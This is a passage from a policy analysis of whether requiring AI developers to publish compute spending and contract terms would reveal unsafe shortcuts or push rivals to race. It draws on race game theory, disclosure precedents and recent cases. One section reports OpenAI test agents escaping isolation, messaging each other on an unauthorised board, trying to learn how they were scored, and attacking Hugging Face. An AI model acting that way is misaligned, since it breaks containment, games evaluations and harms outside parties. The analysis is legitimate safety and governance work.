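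| Oil and mining payments, Europe and Canada, 2014–2017 | Sums of money, by project | Campaigners, journalists | Payments up 12%, investment down 28% relative to rivals |

### Where AI contracts and compute would fit

In the two cases with the best evidence of safer conduct, an inspector had already decided that a company had broken a rule, so readers did not have to judge for themselves whether a mine was safe. A developer's chip purchases and contract values don't come with such a judgement, because no agency inspects developers in this way and no law specifies how much compute should go to safety work. Press releases about penalties under California's SB 53 would be much closer to OSHA's policy than a spending report would.

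Contract text is more like the disclosures that worked, because most readers can form an opinion of a clause that seeks "minimal refusal rates", just as they can of a missing guardrail. Slovakia, the only case in which governments published the contracts themselves, also had the most encouraging purchasing results, although other reforms make the effect of publication hard to isolate. But the European evidence suggests that publication may change the buyer's behaviour as much as the seller's. If the Pentagon's clauses became public, its officials might stop proposing some of them, which could matter more for safety than any change at the developers. They might also choose suppliers more cautiously and end up with worse ones, as European officials seem to have done on complex projects.

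The mining rule offers a low-cost model for disclosing contract amounts. Information about developers' government work is scattered across databases, in one case under the name AIQ Phase, much as mine violations used to be listed under subsidiaries. A rule could require each developer to list all its government agreements in its annual report, even those too small to be material to investors, as Congress did for mine-safety citations. Investors would probably respond differently, though, because an imminent danger order threatens a mine's profits, while a military contract usually adds to a developer's. A developer's share price might therefore rise on news that worries safety researchers.

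Compute purchases most resemble the oil payments. Both appear in two sets of books, so reporting a false figure is risky. But people who suspected an oil company of underpaying could compare its payments with those of other companies, or with the terms of a licence. Compute has no equivalent to the Global Witness handbook, because nobody knows what amount would count as suspicious.

Figures for how a developer divides its compute would share the main weakness of the Toxic Release Inventory, which is self-reporting. The developer would choose the labels, so it could raise its safety percentage by relabelling tests it already ran. Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed letting a regulator set the measurement rules and inspect the records, which would help, as air monitors did for emissions.

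It is less clear whether anyone could act on the figures. Press releases worked where unions were strong, and few AI researchers are union members. They have some bargaining power because they are scarce and can easily move to a rival, but 950 Google employees could not stop the company's Pentagon agreement. Heese and Leonelli's results suggest that publication would be more effective if the law also protected employees who report problems, since staff can recognise misconduct that a published total would not reveal.

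Publicity may also have less effect on AI developers than it had on construction and manufacturing firms. OSHA's releases put little-known firms in the local paper, and other firms realised they could be next. Reporters already follow the few leading AI developers closely. Disclosure would probably add the most for facts that reporters cannot get now, such as contract terms, and the least for total spending, which Epoch AI and others can already estimate.

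In Rauter's study, the oil companies that disclosed behaved better but lost some licences to competitors that did not disclose. The same could happen under a mandate that covers only some AI developers. If a rule applied only to companies above a revenue threshold, or only to American ones, a government that wanted fewer restrictions could take its business to a developer that did not have to publish its terms.

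It would also be hard to find out whether an AI mandate had worked. Christensen and colleagues could measure the effect of the mining rule because inspectors had recorded violations and mine operators had reported injuries at thousands of mines for years before it began, and both continued to do so afterwards. Nobody has a comparable record of skipped tests or weakened safeguards at AI developers. If a mandate took effect before regulators had collected several years of incident reports, a later rise in reported incidents could mean either more accidents or more honest reporting.

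## Would rivals who see each other's spending take more risks?

If every leading developer had to publish its spending, each would see how hard its rivals were competing. A developer might respond by hurrying and testing less, as Charnock and colleagues fear, or it might learn that it was far enough ahead to take its time. Data on how AI developers react to each other are scarce, so researchers have mostly used game theory to work out what each developer would do if it expected the others to pursue their own interests.

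### Why a narrow lead is dangerous

The best-known model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI:

1. Each team has a capability somewhere between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions).
3. The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety level, builds the AI first.
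4. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 it does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know both capabilities. Call the leader's advantage in capability *d* and its safety level *s*. If the laggard accepts defeat, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader's AI works with probability *s*. To win, the laggard must cut its own safety level to just below *s* − *d*, and it can then expect about *s* − *d*. It accepts defeat if

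*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *d*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without tempting the laggard to overtake, so it chooses a safety level of *s* = *d*/*e*, or full safety if its lead exceeds *e*. Armstrong and colleagues report the same result.

When enmity is 0.5, a leader that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. A leader that is 0.4 ahead chooses 0.8, and the chance falls to 20 percent. A leader that is at least 0.5 ahead takes every precaution.

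Learning a rival's capability can make a team take more risks or fewer, depending on how close the rival is. A team that knows only its own capability has to guess its rival's. With two teams and enmity of 0.5, its best safety level is its capability divided by 1.5, up to a maximum of 1, so a team with a capability of 1.2 chooses 0.8. If it then learns that its rival is at 1.1, it lowers its safety level to 0.2, but if it learns that its rival is at 0.7, it raises its safety level to 1.

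The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give the average chance of disaster over all possible pairs of capabilities. Precautions can change a score by at most 1, so a higher µ means that capability matters more relative to cutting corners.

| Maximum capability (µ) | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
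| 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |

*Two teams, enmity 0.5.*

Teams that know nothing about their rivals or themselves take no risks here, because each has an equal chance of winning and would gain little by cutting corners. But developers can test their own models, so a disclosure rule would move them from the third column towards the fourth.

At µ = 5, making both teams' capabilities public triples the risk of disaster. A winner that knows only its own capability cuts corners if that capability is below 1.5. This happens 9 percent of the time, because both teams must be that weak, and the winner then takes a one-in-three risk of disaster on average. When both capabilities are public, the winner cuts corners whenever its lead is under 0.5, however strong the teams are. This happens 19 percent of the time, with an average risk of about one in two.

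Armstrong and colleagues warn that more information increases the danger, but acknowledge that this isn't true when enmity and µ are low. In this example, knowing the rival's capability raises the risk only if µ is above about 1.7.

### When rivals learn that they are far apart

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck. They write about states racing for a dangerous military technology, and in their model a team with a score advantage of *k* wins with probability

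1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × *k*)),

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. With an advantage of 0.2, the leader wins 55 percent of the time at *m* = 1, 73 percent at *m* = 5 and 88 percent at *m* = 10. As *m* grows without limit, luck disappears and the leader's safety level is again the lead divided by enmity.

When capabilities are revealed, states that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close drastically reduce safety. Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness (*m*). In a simulation with enmity of 0.9, public information was more dangerous than private information only when *m* was above about 6. When *m* is lower, luck matters more, so a small cut in safety adds little to a state's chance of winning and close rivals have less reason to make one.

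Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built them quickly. By 1961 the Americans had 40 and the Soviets had 4, so an honest Soviet disclosure might have prevented the rush. The public launch of Sputnik in 1957 had the opposite effect, because it showed the Americans that they had a close rival and started the space race. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases don't test it. Building missiles faster is also not the same as skipping precautions.

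It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a new technology improves on an existing one in predictable ways. That arguably describes developers who train each model with more compute than the last, and high decisiveness would be a reason against disclosure. But the models assume a single winner. If several developers reach a similar level at about the same time and share the market, a developer loses less by being slightly behind and has less reason to gamble.

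### What happens when unsafe firms are found out

Disclosure can also expose unsafe conduct itself. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) studies this with an evolutionary model in which developers tend to copy whichever strategy has earned the most. Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some start safe and then copy their rival's last move. Safe work costs money, while unsafe work is faster but brings a risk of a setback that wipes out the developer's gains. Each round, others also discover an unsafe developer with probability *p*, and it then earns nothing for that round.

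In the paper's main example, two safe developers each earn 1 per round. An unsafe developer facing a safe one earns 2.4, because it works 1.5 times as fast and pays nothing for safety. If its chance of being discovered is *p*, it can expect to earn 2.4 × (1 − *p*). Leaving setbacks aside, once *p* exceeds 58 percent, it earns less in the market for current products than it would by being safe.

Because of the final prize, higher *p* curbs unsafe development in long races but barely affects short ones. Suppose the first developer to finish wins 10,000. If the race takes 100 rounds at the safe speed, an unsafe developer finishes in 67 and earns about 150 per round from the prize alone. Raising *p* from 0 to 1 reduces its total by less than 2 percent, so discovery hardly deters it. If the race takes a million rounds, the prize is worth about a hundredth of a unit per round, and *p* largely determines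 whether unsafe development is worthwhile. To deter a developer that thinks the finish is near, exposure would have to make it lose the prize, for example by barring it from releasing the model.

Han and colleagues also find that more detection can leave developers worse off on average. When setbacks are unlikely and the race is long, the gains from faster work can outweigh the losses. When setbacks are likely, developers' average payoffs are highest at an intermediate level of detection. But these payoffs leave out harm to the public, which is the main reason to regulate developers.

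Publishing a compute bill would raise *p* only as far as readers could recognise a shortcut in it.

### Watching for a rival to stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He said, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two such firms could stop without such an agreement.

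In their model, both firms advance at the same speed until they choose to stop, and they cannot restart. While either firm is advancing, there is a risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If the risk is low compared with the profit from advancing, each firm carries on whatever its rival does, so seeing the rival makes no difference. If the risk is high, each prefers to stop as long as the other stops too.

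Two rival firms can avoid racing to disaster if each sees immediately when the other stops. Eventually the technology becomes so dangerous that a firm would stop even if its rival had already stopped and could never catch up. Either firm can safely stop at that point, because the other will see it and stop as well. If the other firm finds out only after a delay, the firm that stops first falls behind while its rival keeps advancing, and the risk of disaster continues. With a long enough delay, neither firm is willing to stop first, and both may race until disaster strikes.

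In one numerical example, with profits discounted at 10 percent a year, stopping first is worthwhile as long as news takes less than 15 years on average to arrive. But the example assumes that racing carries a roughly 63 percent chance of disaster in the first year. Firms that think the danger is much smaller would need the news to arrive sooner, or would not stop at all.

Faster news can also do harm if the firms distrust each other. Suppose each firm thinks its rival has an 8 percent chance of ever being willing to stop. With slow news, the two could stop together on an agreed date. Once the average delay falls below about 2.3 years, the agreement collapses, because each firm would rather keep going and check whether the other has really stopped, now that it can find out sooner. Stopping becomes possible again when the delay falls below about seven months, because a willing rival would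 then respond quickly to a firm that stopped first. In this example, the problem arises only when each firm puts the chance that its rival would stop between roughly 7 and 12 percent. Above that range, faster news never makes a race to disaster certain.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can speed up, slow down and restart. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of it. Firms can therefore avoid the risk by "pacing", or advancing only as fast as safety research does. But each firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival releases a model, so a firm could race in secret until its next release and build a lead before its rival responded.

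How much delay an agreement can survive depends on the danger. Using the profit and discount rates from one of the paper's examples, with safety research advancing at half the firms' top speed and a constant disaster rate whenever capability is ahead of it, the results are:

| Disaster rate while ahead of safety research | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None, since firms race even without a delay |
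| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any delay |

The units are arbitrary, so only the pattern matters. The more dangerous firms think racing is, the longer a delay they can tolerate before learning that a rival has cheated. Firms can also gain by committing to reveal their internal progress before release, for instance by having an outside evaluator such as METR work inside the company.

### How well spending stands in for capability

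Rivals in these models observe capability, progress or conduct, but a disclosure mandate would show them each other's spending. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that attributes such as military spending determine a state's capability. Armstrong and colleagues are more doubtful of this link, noting that organisations know their resources but not how hard AI is to build or which methods will work.

Long delivery times make a developer's total compute commitments a weak guide to how good its models are now. Only about 8 percent of Anthropic's commitments fell due within a year of September 2026, and one of its largest expected orders will not start to arrive until 2028, so a rival would mainly learn from the total how much compute Anthropic plans to have in several years. The rival could respond by ordering more chips, but most of them would not arrive for a long time, and short-term capacity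 is expensive, so cutting a month of testing would be a much quicker response.

Developers also differ in efficiency and in how they allocate compute, so a race can be close despite a large gap in spending. By Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI had about 46 percent more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025. If OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training, as Epoch AI estimates, and Anthropic used two-thirds, as its accounts for early 2026 suggest, OpenAI's lead in research compute would be only about 10 percent, and a slightly better training method could eliminate it. This comparison is rough because the two shares come from different periods. Rivals who see total spending could also overestimate the threat from a developer that uses most of its compute to serve customers.

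The models by Armstrong and Emery-Xu hold each team's capability fixed, but AI developers can change theirs. Emery-Xu and colleagues hold it fixed because they think military technology races are too short for states to increase their budgets much. Anthropic, however, more than quadrupled its compute spending within a year. A developer that sees a rival's spending may therefore buy more chips instead of cutting its precautions. Whether that is safer depends on where the danger comes from. In the models by Fudenberg and Koh, it comes from advancing too far too soon, so a faster build-up is risky even if nobody skips a test.

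### Speeding up a race or supporting a slowdown

The same figure can help both a developer trying to win and one checking whether a rival has kept a promise, but it often helps one of them much more than the other.

| Information | Use in a race | Use in checking an agreed slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute commitments | Reveal planned capacity years ahead | Can show a breach of a limit on future compute, but not whether training has stopped |
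| Delivery dates | Help to predict a rival's next large training run | Show when a rival will be most able to break away |
| Compute used for training | Reveals how hard a rival is pushing | A direct check, if someone verifies the developer's labels |
| Tests of internal models | Reveal the true gap between developers | Show whether a rival has advanced in secret |

Spending is particularly poor evidence of a pause in training. If Anthropic stopped training new models, its compute bill might barely change, because it owes several suppliers fixed minimum payments and could use the idle chips to serve customers. Accounts also appear weeks after the quarter ends, and a rival would need more time to interpret them.

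Purchase commitments would be more useful for a long-term agreement to limit compute, because new capacity takes years to build, suppliers record the same contracts in their own books, and a breach would show up well before the chips arrived. A developer would also struggle to hide a very large order if its suppliers had to disclose it, as SpaceX did.

An outside evaluator could verify a slowdown by examining each developer's training runs and internal models, then telling the others only whether everyone was complying. This would reassure rivals without revealing how close the race is, which is the information most likely to make them cut corners. The limits on perplexity that OpenAI's leaders proposed would need similar checks on unreleased models. METR's assessment of four developers shows that such access is possible, although it did not enforce any agreement between them.

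One advantage of public disclosure over such a private arrangement is that outsiders could see whether the agreement was working and whether developers were using it as cover to restrict competition, for example by holding back new products to protect their profits.

### Evidence from players and from firms

No study appears to have examined how AI developers changed their safety work after a rival disclosed its spending. The closest experimental evidence comes from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Domingos and Han, 2026), in which pairs of volunteers repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and brought a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20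 percent chance of ending after each round. The player in front won 100 but could lose everything. The probability of that loss rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development.

The researchers set the maximum probability of this loss at 10, 60 or 90 percent. Their planned comparison of the two higher levels found no clear difference. A later exploratory analysis linked unsafe choices to being behind, to the opponent's previous move and to the player's own first move. This supports the idea that seeing a rival ahead encourages risk-taking, but because the analysis was exploratory, another experiment is needed to confirm it. The researchers also did not vary how much players could see, so the results cannot show whether hiding the score would have made players more careful.

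Pham and colleagues ran the same game with seven language models. The models' behavior varied widely, and some could recite the rules but not keep track of the race. Their choices are therefore a poor guide to what a company's managers would do.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of a role-playing game in which participants act as governments and AI companies. Races usually developed between the companies, which stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI at about the same time. Governments usually had to impose agreements to slow down, and even then deception was common. Players also spied on each other in most games, so keeping figures out of public view did not keep them from rivals. These are the impressions of the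 people who ran the game, and players face no real consequences for acting recklessly.

Evidence from real companies is indirect. The European accounting study by Breuer and colleagues suggests that firms learn from what their competitors publish, but it did not measure safety.

The clearest case of a developer acting while a rival's terms were public is OpenAI's contract for classified use, signed when Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was already public. Outsiders cannot read the terms OpenAI accepted, so it is unclear whether it won the work by taking more risk. Publishing both contracts would help to settle that, but it would also show every other developer how much risk it would have to accept to compete.

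Secrecy about spending has not prevented shortcuts either, since OpenAI cut its testing time before SpaceX or Anthropic had published a single compute contract.

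## Can spending and contract figures reveal an unsafe shortcut?

When OpenAI cut its testers' time from six months to a few days, it probably saved very little money, so the change would barely have shown in its accounts. Several other faults at AI developers have come to light through sources other than spending and contract disclosures, which makes it possible to check what a published figure or document would have revealed, how early, and to whom.

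### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In the announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised the effort 20 percent of the compute it had secured by that date. It did not promise all of this compute to the new team, because it expected many teams to contribute.

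OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, days after Sutskever and Leike announced that they were leaving. The following week, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never come close to receiving the promised share. About six people familiar with the team's work told him that it received far less than that in the quarterly compute budget, and that senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. A later New Yorker investigation, summarised by Tech Brew, put the team's share at about 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware.

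Publishing OpenAI's compute purchases would not have exposed the shortfall, because purchase records show how many chips a company has, not which team uses them. Readers would have needed to know how much compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, how much it then gave to this research each quarter, and the rule for counting that compute toward the promise. OpenAI seems to have had no such rule. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether the promise meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 to 2 percent at first with most of it in the fourth year. Under the last interpretation, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it disbanded the team.

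Growth would have made the figures even harder to interpret. OpenAI's compute, measured by power, tripled during 2024 and by the end of 2025 was more than nine times its level at the end of 2023. If "secured to date" meant roughly the amount at the end of 2023, the pledged fifth would have been 7 percent of the total a year later and 2 percent by the end of 2025. A developer that kept its pledge by setting aside that fixed amount would have published a safety share that fell by about nine-tenths in two years. The calculation is rough because the pledge may also have covered capacity that OpenAI had ordered but not received.

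With a clear definition, a quarterly figure could have been public by the end of 2023, about five months before Kahn's article. The team's members knew how little compute they had, but they had reason to keep quiet because OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back departing employees' shares if they criticised the company. Kahn's sources spoke anonymously. Sam Altman said he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing it.

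### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks, and the agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. They seem mostly to have been trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test. OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off, and its executives went ahead with testing after two employees warned them about poor monitoring. California sued the company in November, alleging that it should have foreseen the attack because its safeguards were inadequate.

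No purchase record would have revealed the danger, because the test would have used the same chips, from the same suppliers and at the same price, if OpenAI had isolated the agents properly. A compute allocation figure might even have misled readers. Developers normally count tests of dangerous abilities as safety work, so the compute these agents used could have raised the share that OpenAI reported as going to safety.

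A description of how OpenAI monitored and isolated its internal models would have been more useful than spending or contract figures, especially if the company had to publish it before the test. The employees who had warned the executives, or a regulator's inspector, could have checked it against what they saw at the company. Incident reports describe the fault directly, but only after the harm. In September, OpenAI said it would regularly publish reports of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, and it released six, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

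Compute figures could have shown part of OpenAI's response to the attack. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company paused some training afterward. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* reports a pause of a few weeks in OpenAI's largest training run, which was probably the same decision. If OpenAI had published its compute allocation every fortnight, readers would have seen training compute drop, but they could not have told from the figure alone whether the cause was caution, a technical failure or a surge in customers.

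### The disputed Pentagon clause

Only the signed text of OpenAI's Pentagon agreement could settle whether the company accepted a clause on "minimal refusal rates". Under a rule like Britain's, which requires publication within 90 days, the United States would have had to publish the version agreed on February 6, 2026, by May 7, four months before The Intercept's report. Officials might still have redacted the clause.

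The February 27 amendment had already changed the agreement by May, so readers would have needed both versions to see the difference. If OpenAI is right that the wording appeared only in a draft, a rule covering only signed contracts would have cleared the company without revealing what the Pentagon had asked for.

### What Anthropic's accounts leave open

Anthropic has published more detailed accounts than any other developer of its kind, but they still can't reveal a cut in safety research. The table combines Tom's Hardware's breakdown of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 with two invented figures for the share spent on safety.

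| First half of 2026 | If safety is 5% of the research line | If safety is 15% |
|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $8.95 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $2.38 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access, at most (estimate) | $0.64 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least (estimate) | $5.93 billion | $5.93 billion |
| *Safety work within that line (not in the accounts)* | *$0.30 billion* | *$0.89 billion* |
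| *Everything else within it (not in the accounts)* | *$5.63 billion* | *$5.04 billion* |

Anthropic pools its chips, so it can move them from one use to another without signing a new contract. It could have tripled its safety compute, at a cost of almost $600 million in six months, or cut it by two-thirds, without changing its purchase commitments or any total that outsiders can see.

Anthropic has published figures on how much of its research compute goes to safety work, but not in its accounts. They appear in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026, which also covers how much research AI does and how well people oversee AI agents. In one week in July, about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. For research that AI itself carried out, the share was about 12 percent. *Anthropic warns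 AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that the prospectus they reviewed did not disclose safety spending. Investors can sue over a false statement in a prospectus much more easily than the public can over one in a blog post.

Six percent of the $5.93 billion would be about $356 million. That is only a guide to the scale, because the sample week fell after the half-year ended and the $5.93 billion includes employees' everyday use of Claude.

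### What an allocation line would add, and how to game it

If developers regularly reported how much compute they use for safety, readers could follow one developer over time. If Anthropic's 6 percent fell to 2 percent, employees and journalists could ask why. Regular figures would also replace guesses such as the split assumed in Gan's model, which puts safety at about 9 percent of research compute, one and a half times the share Anthropic reported for its sample week.

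News outlets have already interpreted Anthropic's number differently. Reuters reported it as the share of AI research compute that went to safety work. Ghaffary reported in Bloomberg that 6 to 12 percent of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring", a narrower activity measured against a larger total. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic warned that compute is an imperfect measure of safety investment because some of the research depends more on people than on chips. Anthropic also acknowledged that developers have no standard method for producing such figures.

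The absence of a standard matters because the same training run can make a model both safer and easier to sell. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it more useful to customers and less likely to do something harmful that nobody asked for. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of research compute: 4 on work that only improves safety, 10 on work that improves both safety and the product, and 86 on work that only makes models more capable. Its safety share is 4 percent if it counts the mixed work as capability research, 9 percent if it splits the mixed work equally, and 14 percent if it counts all of it as safety. Anthropic says it counted work that advanced safety and capabilities equally as capability research, which is the cautious choice. A less scrupulous developer could do the same research and publish a figure more than three times as high.

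A developer could also improve its figure in ways that involve no false label:

- It could pick a good week. Anthropic's share comes from a single sample week, and nothing would stop another company from scheduling its safety tests for the week it planned to measure.
- It could give safety researchers its oldest chips, as OpenAI reportedly did. If an old chip does a third of the work of a new one, a team with 6 percent of the chip-hours has only about 2 percent of the computing power.
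- It could repeat tests that it has already run, which uses compute and teaches it very little.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) designed a disclosure system that would block some of these tricks, though its main purpose is to let outsiders verify a slowdown in AI development. A developer would log who started each job on its chips, the type of chip, and the code or data involved. It would convert different chips into a common unit, then use AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs into categories. Any job that made models more capable would count as capability research, even if it also improved safety. The developer would publish the results every two weeks or so, and an outside auditor would check them. The developer would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects from outside the capability category. Larger projects would be more likely to be chosen,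 so a big product run labelled as safety would risk discovery.

In their example, a developer that is not slowing down uses 66 percent of its compute to make models more capable, including the 2 percent in which customers' use feeds back into training. It uses 4 percent for research that doesn't make models more capable and another 4 percent for classifiers that check for misuse.

Dean and Larsen acknowledge that a company could still do capability research on compute outside its own logs, or put that research in the wrong category, without anyone telling an outright lie. They therefore want developers to state explicitly, in a document that carries legal liability, that they are doing neither. With stronger auditing, they think the error could be held to about 6 percent even if a company tried hard to cheat. If they mean 6 percent of all compute, the system could easily confirm the kind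 of slowdown they have in mind, in which capability research falls from 66 percent to 20 percent, but it could not reliably tell a developer that spends 4 percent on safety from one that spends 8 percent.

Capability research is also hard to define. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) say they think the boundary is too fuzzy to classify all work correctly. They would rather count harmless work as capability research than let capability research pass as something else, because they expect companies to redescribe their projects to escape a limit. If officials found the definition too hard to apply, Westover and Sheffield would consider removing the exception for narrow safety work. That would make a limit on capability research easier to enforce, but it would leave no separate safety figure to publish.

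### The gap between a rule and its aim

Laws on training data have already run into some of these problems. In a January 2026 paper subtitled "Three Disclosure Fallacies", Shen and colleagues find gaps between what these laws are for and what they require, between what they require and what officials enforce, and between what companies disclose and how they behave.

They call the mismatch between aims and requirements the "specification gap". California's AB 2013, for example, makes developers publish a summary of their training data, including whether it contains personal information. Someone who wants to know whether a developer used their information would need to search the data, and no current law requires developers to allow that. A rule on purchases and contract values would have a similar gap for most of the faults described above.

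| Aim | What a rule on purchases and contract values would provide | What a reader would need |
|---|---|---|
| Check a pledge of compute for safety | Total compute bought | The starting amount, a counting rule and regular allocation figures |
| Detect rushed testing | Total spending | The dates when testers received the model and when the developer released it |
| Detect a badly contained test | The cost of the chips | Rules for monitoring and isolation, and incident reports |
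| Check limits on military use | The maximum value of the agreement | The signed text and every amendment |

An "enforcement gap" arises when nobody checks whether companies' disclosures are complete and truthful. California's AB 2013 doesn't assign enforcement to any agency, so the state would probably have to rely on its unfair competition law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Food labels, often treated as a model for AI disclosure, have a poor record. When the US Food and Drug Administration tested random samples in 1994, it found that 48 percent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Between 1998 and 2008, it obtained only two court injunctions against misleading labels.

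Auditors can check how much compute a developer buys far more easily than how the developer allocates it, but purchase figures are less useful for judging safety.

The remaining problem, the "impact gap", is that accurate disclosure may not change what companies do, or may change it in the wrong way. After American law required food labels to list sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because companies were less likely to be penalized for over-reporting sesame than for omitting it. A developer could likewise find it cheaper to relabel other work as safety research than to do more safety research. And if every leading developer spent about 5 percent on safety, a customer who thought this too little would have no better supplier to choose.

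Shen and colleagues recommend that each rule have one clear objective, use a standard format, and support journalists, researchers and others who can interpret the disclosures for the public. Their evidence comes from training-data laws and food labels, so it shows how a spending rule might fail but doesn't prove that it would.

### Which way investors push

Publishing an accurate safety share could still lead to less safety work, because investors would be among its closest readers and could easily estimate the revenue to be gained by cutting it. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $16.29 billion from paying customers and spent $2.38 billion on compute to serve them, or about $6.80 in revenue for each dollar of compute. Customers wanted more than it could supply. If Anthropic had spent 15 percent of its research line on safety, cutting that share to 5 percent would have freed $593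 million of compute. At the average rate, selling this capacity would have brought in about $4 billion, a quarter of its revenue. The gain would probably have been smaller, since not every extra customer pays the average price and not every chip is suited to serving customers.

What Anthropic has told investors about safety partly supports this worry. Wang and Soni report that in its prospectus, Anthropic describes safety work as "resource-intensive" with unclear returns, and says it competes with computing power and expensive staff for limited funds. Anthropic also told investors that frequent, overlapping releases are inherent to staying at the frontier. But it also said it expects the market to reward reliable and trustworthy systems.

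Commentators have been harsher. In an opinion piece closely examining the S-1, the blogger thezvi thinks that Anthropic wanted to look like a normal company and therefore played down both the danger of its technology and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes David Hsu of the Wharton School, who said that the company is asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

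The S-1 also contains evidence against this reading. Mint reports that the first of its 88 risk factors is that Anthropic's models have behaved in unintended or misaligned ways and may do so again, including by taking harmful actions that nobody directed. The risk section fills 93 pages, compared with 38 in SpaceX's filing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A company that wanted to hide the danger would be unlikely to put it first. However, Anthropic presents much of this danger as a threat to its business, through incidents, regulation and loss of reputation. Companies also have a legal reason to list many risks, because shareholders who sue have a weaker case if the company warned them. The section also gives no figure for what Anthropic spends to reduce the risks.

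Investors showed little alarm. Anthropic's shares opened 34 percent above the offer price, though buyers may already have taken the risks into account. Slower growth seems to have worried them more. According to thezvi, the company's value on prediction markets fell by about 4 percent on the news that revenue had grown 45 percent in three months.

Outside shareholders cannot simply vote for less safety work at Anthropic, because its seven founders jointly hold a share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. But outside shareholders can sell, which makes it more expensive for the company to raise money and reduces the value of its employees' shares. 80,000 Hours argues that every week a company holds back also gives its rivals a chance to win over customers, investors and researchers. Its example is OpenAI, which paused its largest training run to improve security and then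 released the model, Astra, although outside testers had said they could not tell whether it was safe.

Employees may push for more safety research. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Within about a week, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had both called for slower development, though Ghaffary's account does not show that Coxon's resignation was the reason. A published safety share would help someone like Coxon argue for more safety research and help an investor argue for less, and a developer about to raise money would probably listen to the investor first.

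## What a mandate could require, and the legal limits on it

A mandate's benefits would depend on which companies it covered, what they had to publish, how soon, and what happened to those that refused. Some designs would also be much easier to defend in court. Since 2013, American judges have blocked parts of several disclosure laws, and Congress has cancelled one disclosure rule.

### Which companies to cover

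In 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed two different tests for which developers to cover. Its May letter on safety reviews set the threshold at $100 million a year of training compute or $500 million a year of AI revenue, counting affiliated companies together so that a developer couldn't avoid the test by splitting itself up. Its narrower August blueprint would cover only developers that both spend $100 million and train a model with at least 10²⁶ operations. The May test could therefore cover a company that earned a lot from a smaller model, while the August test would not.

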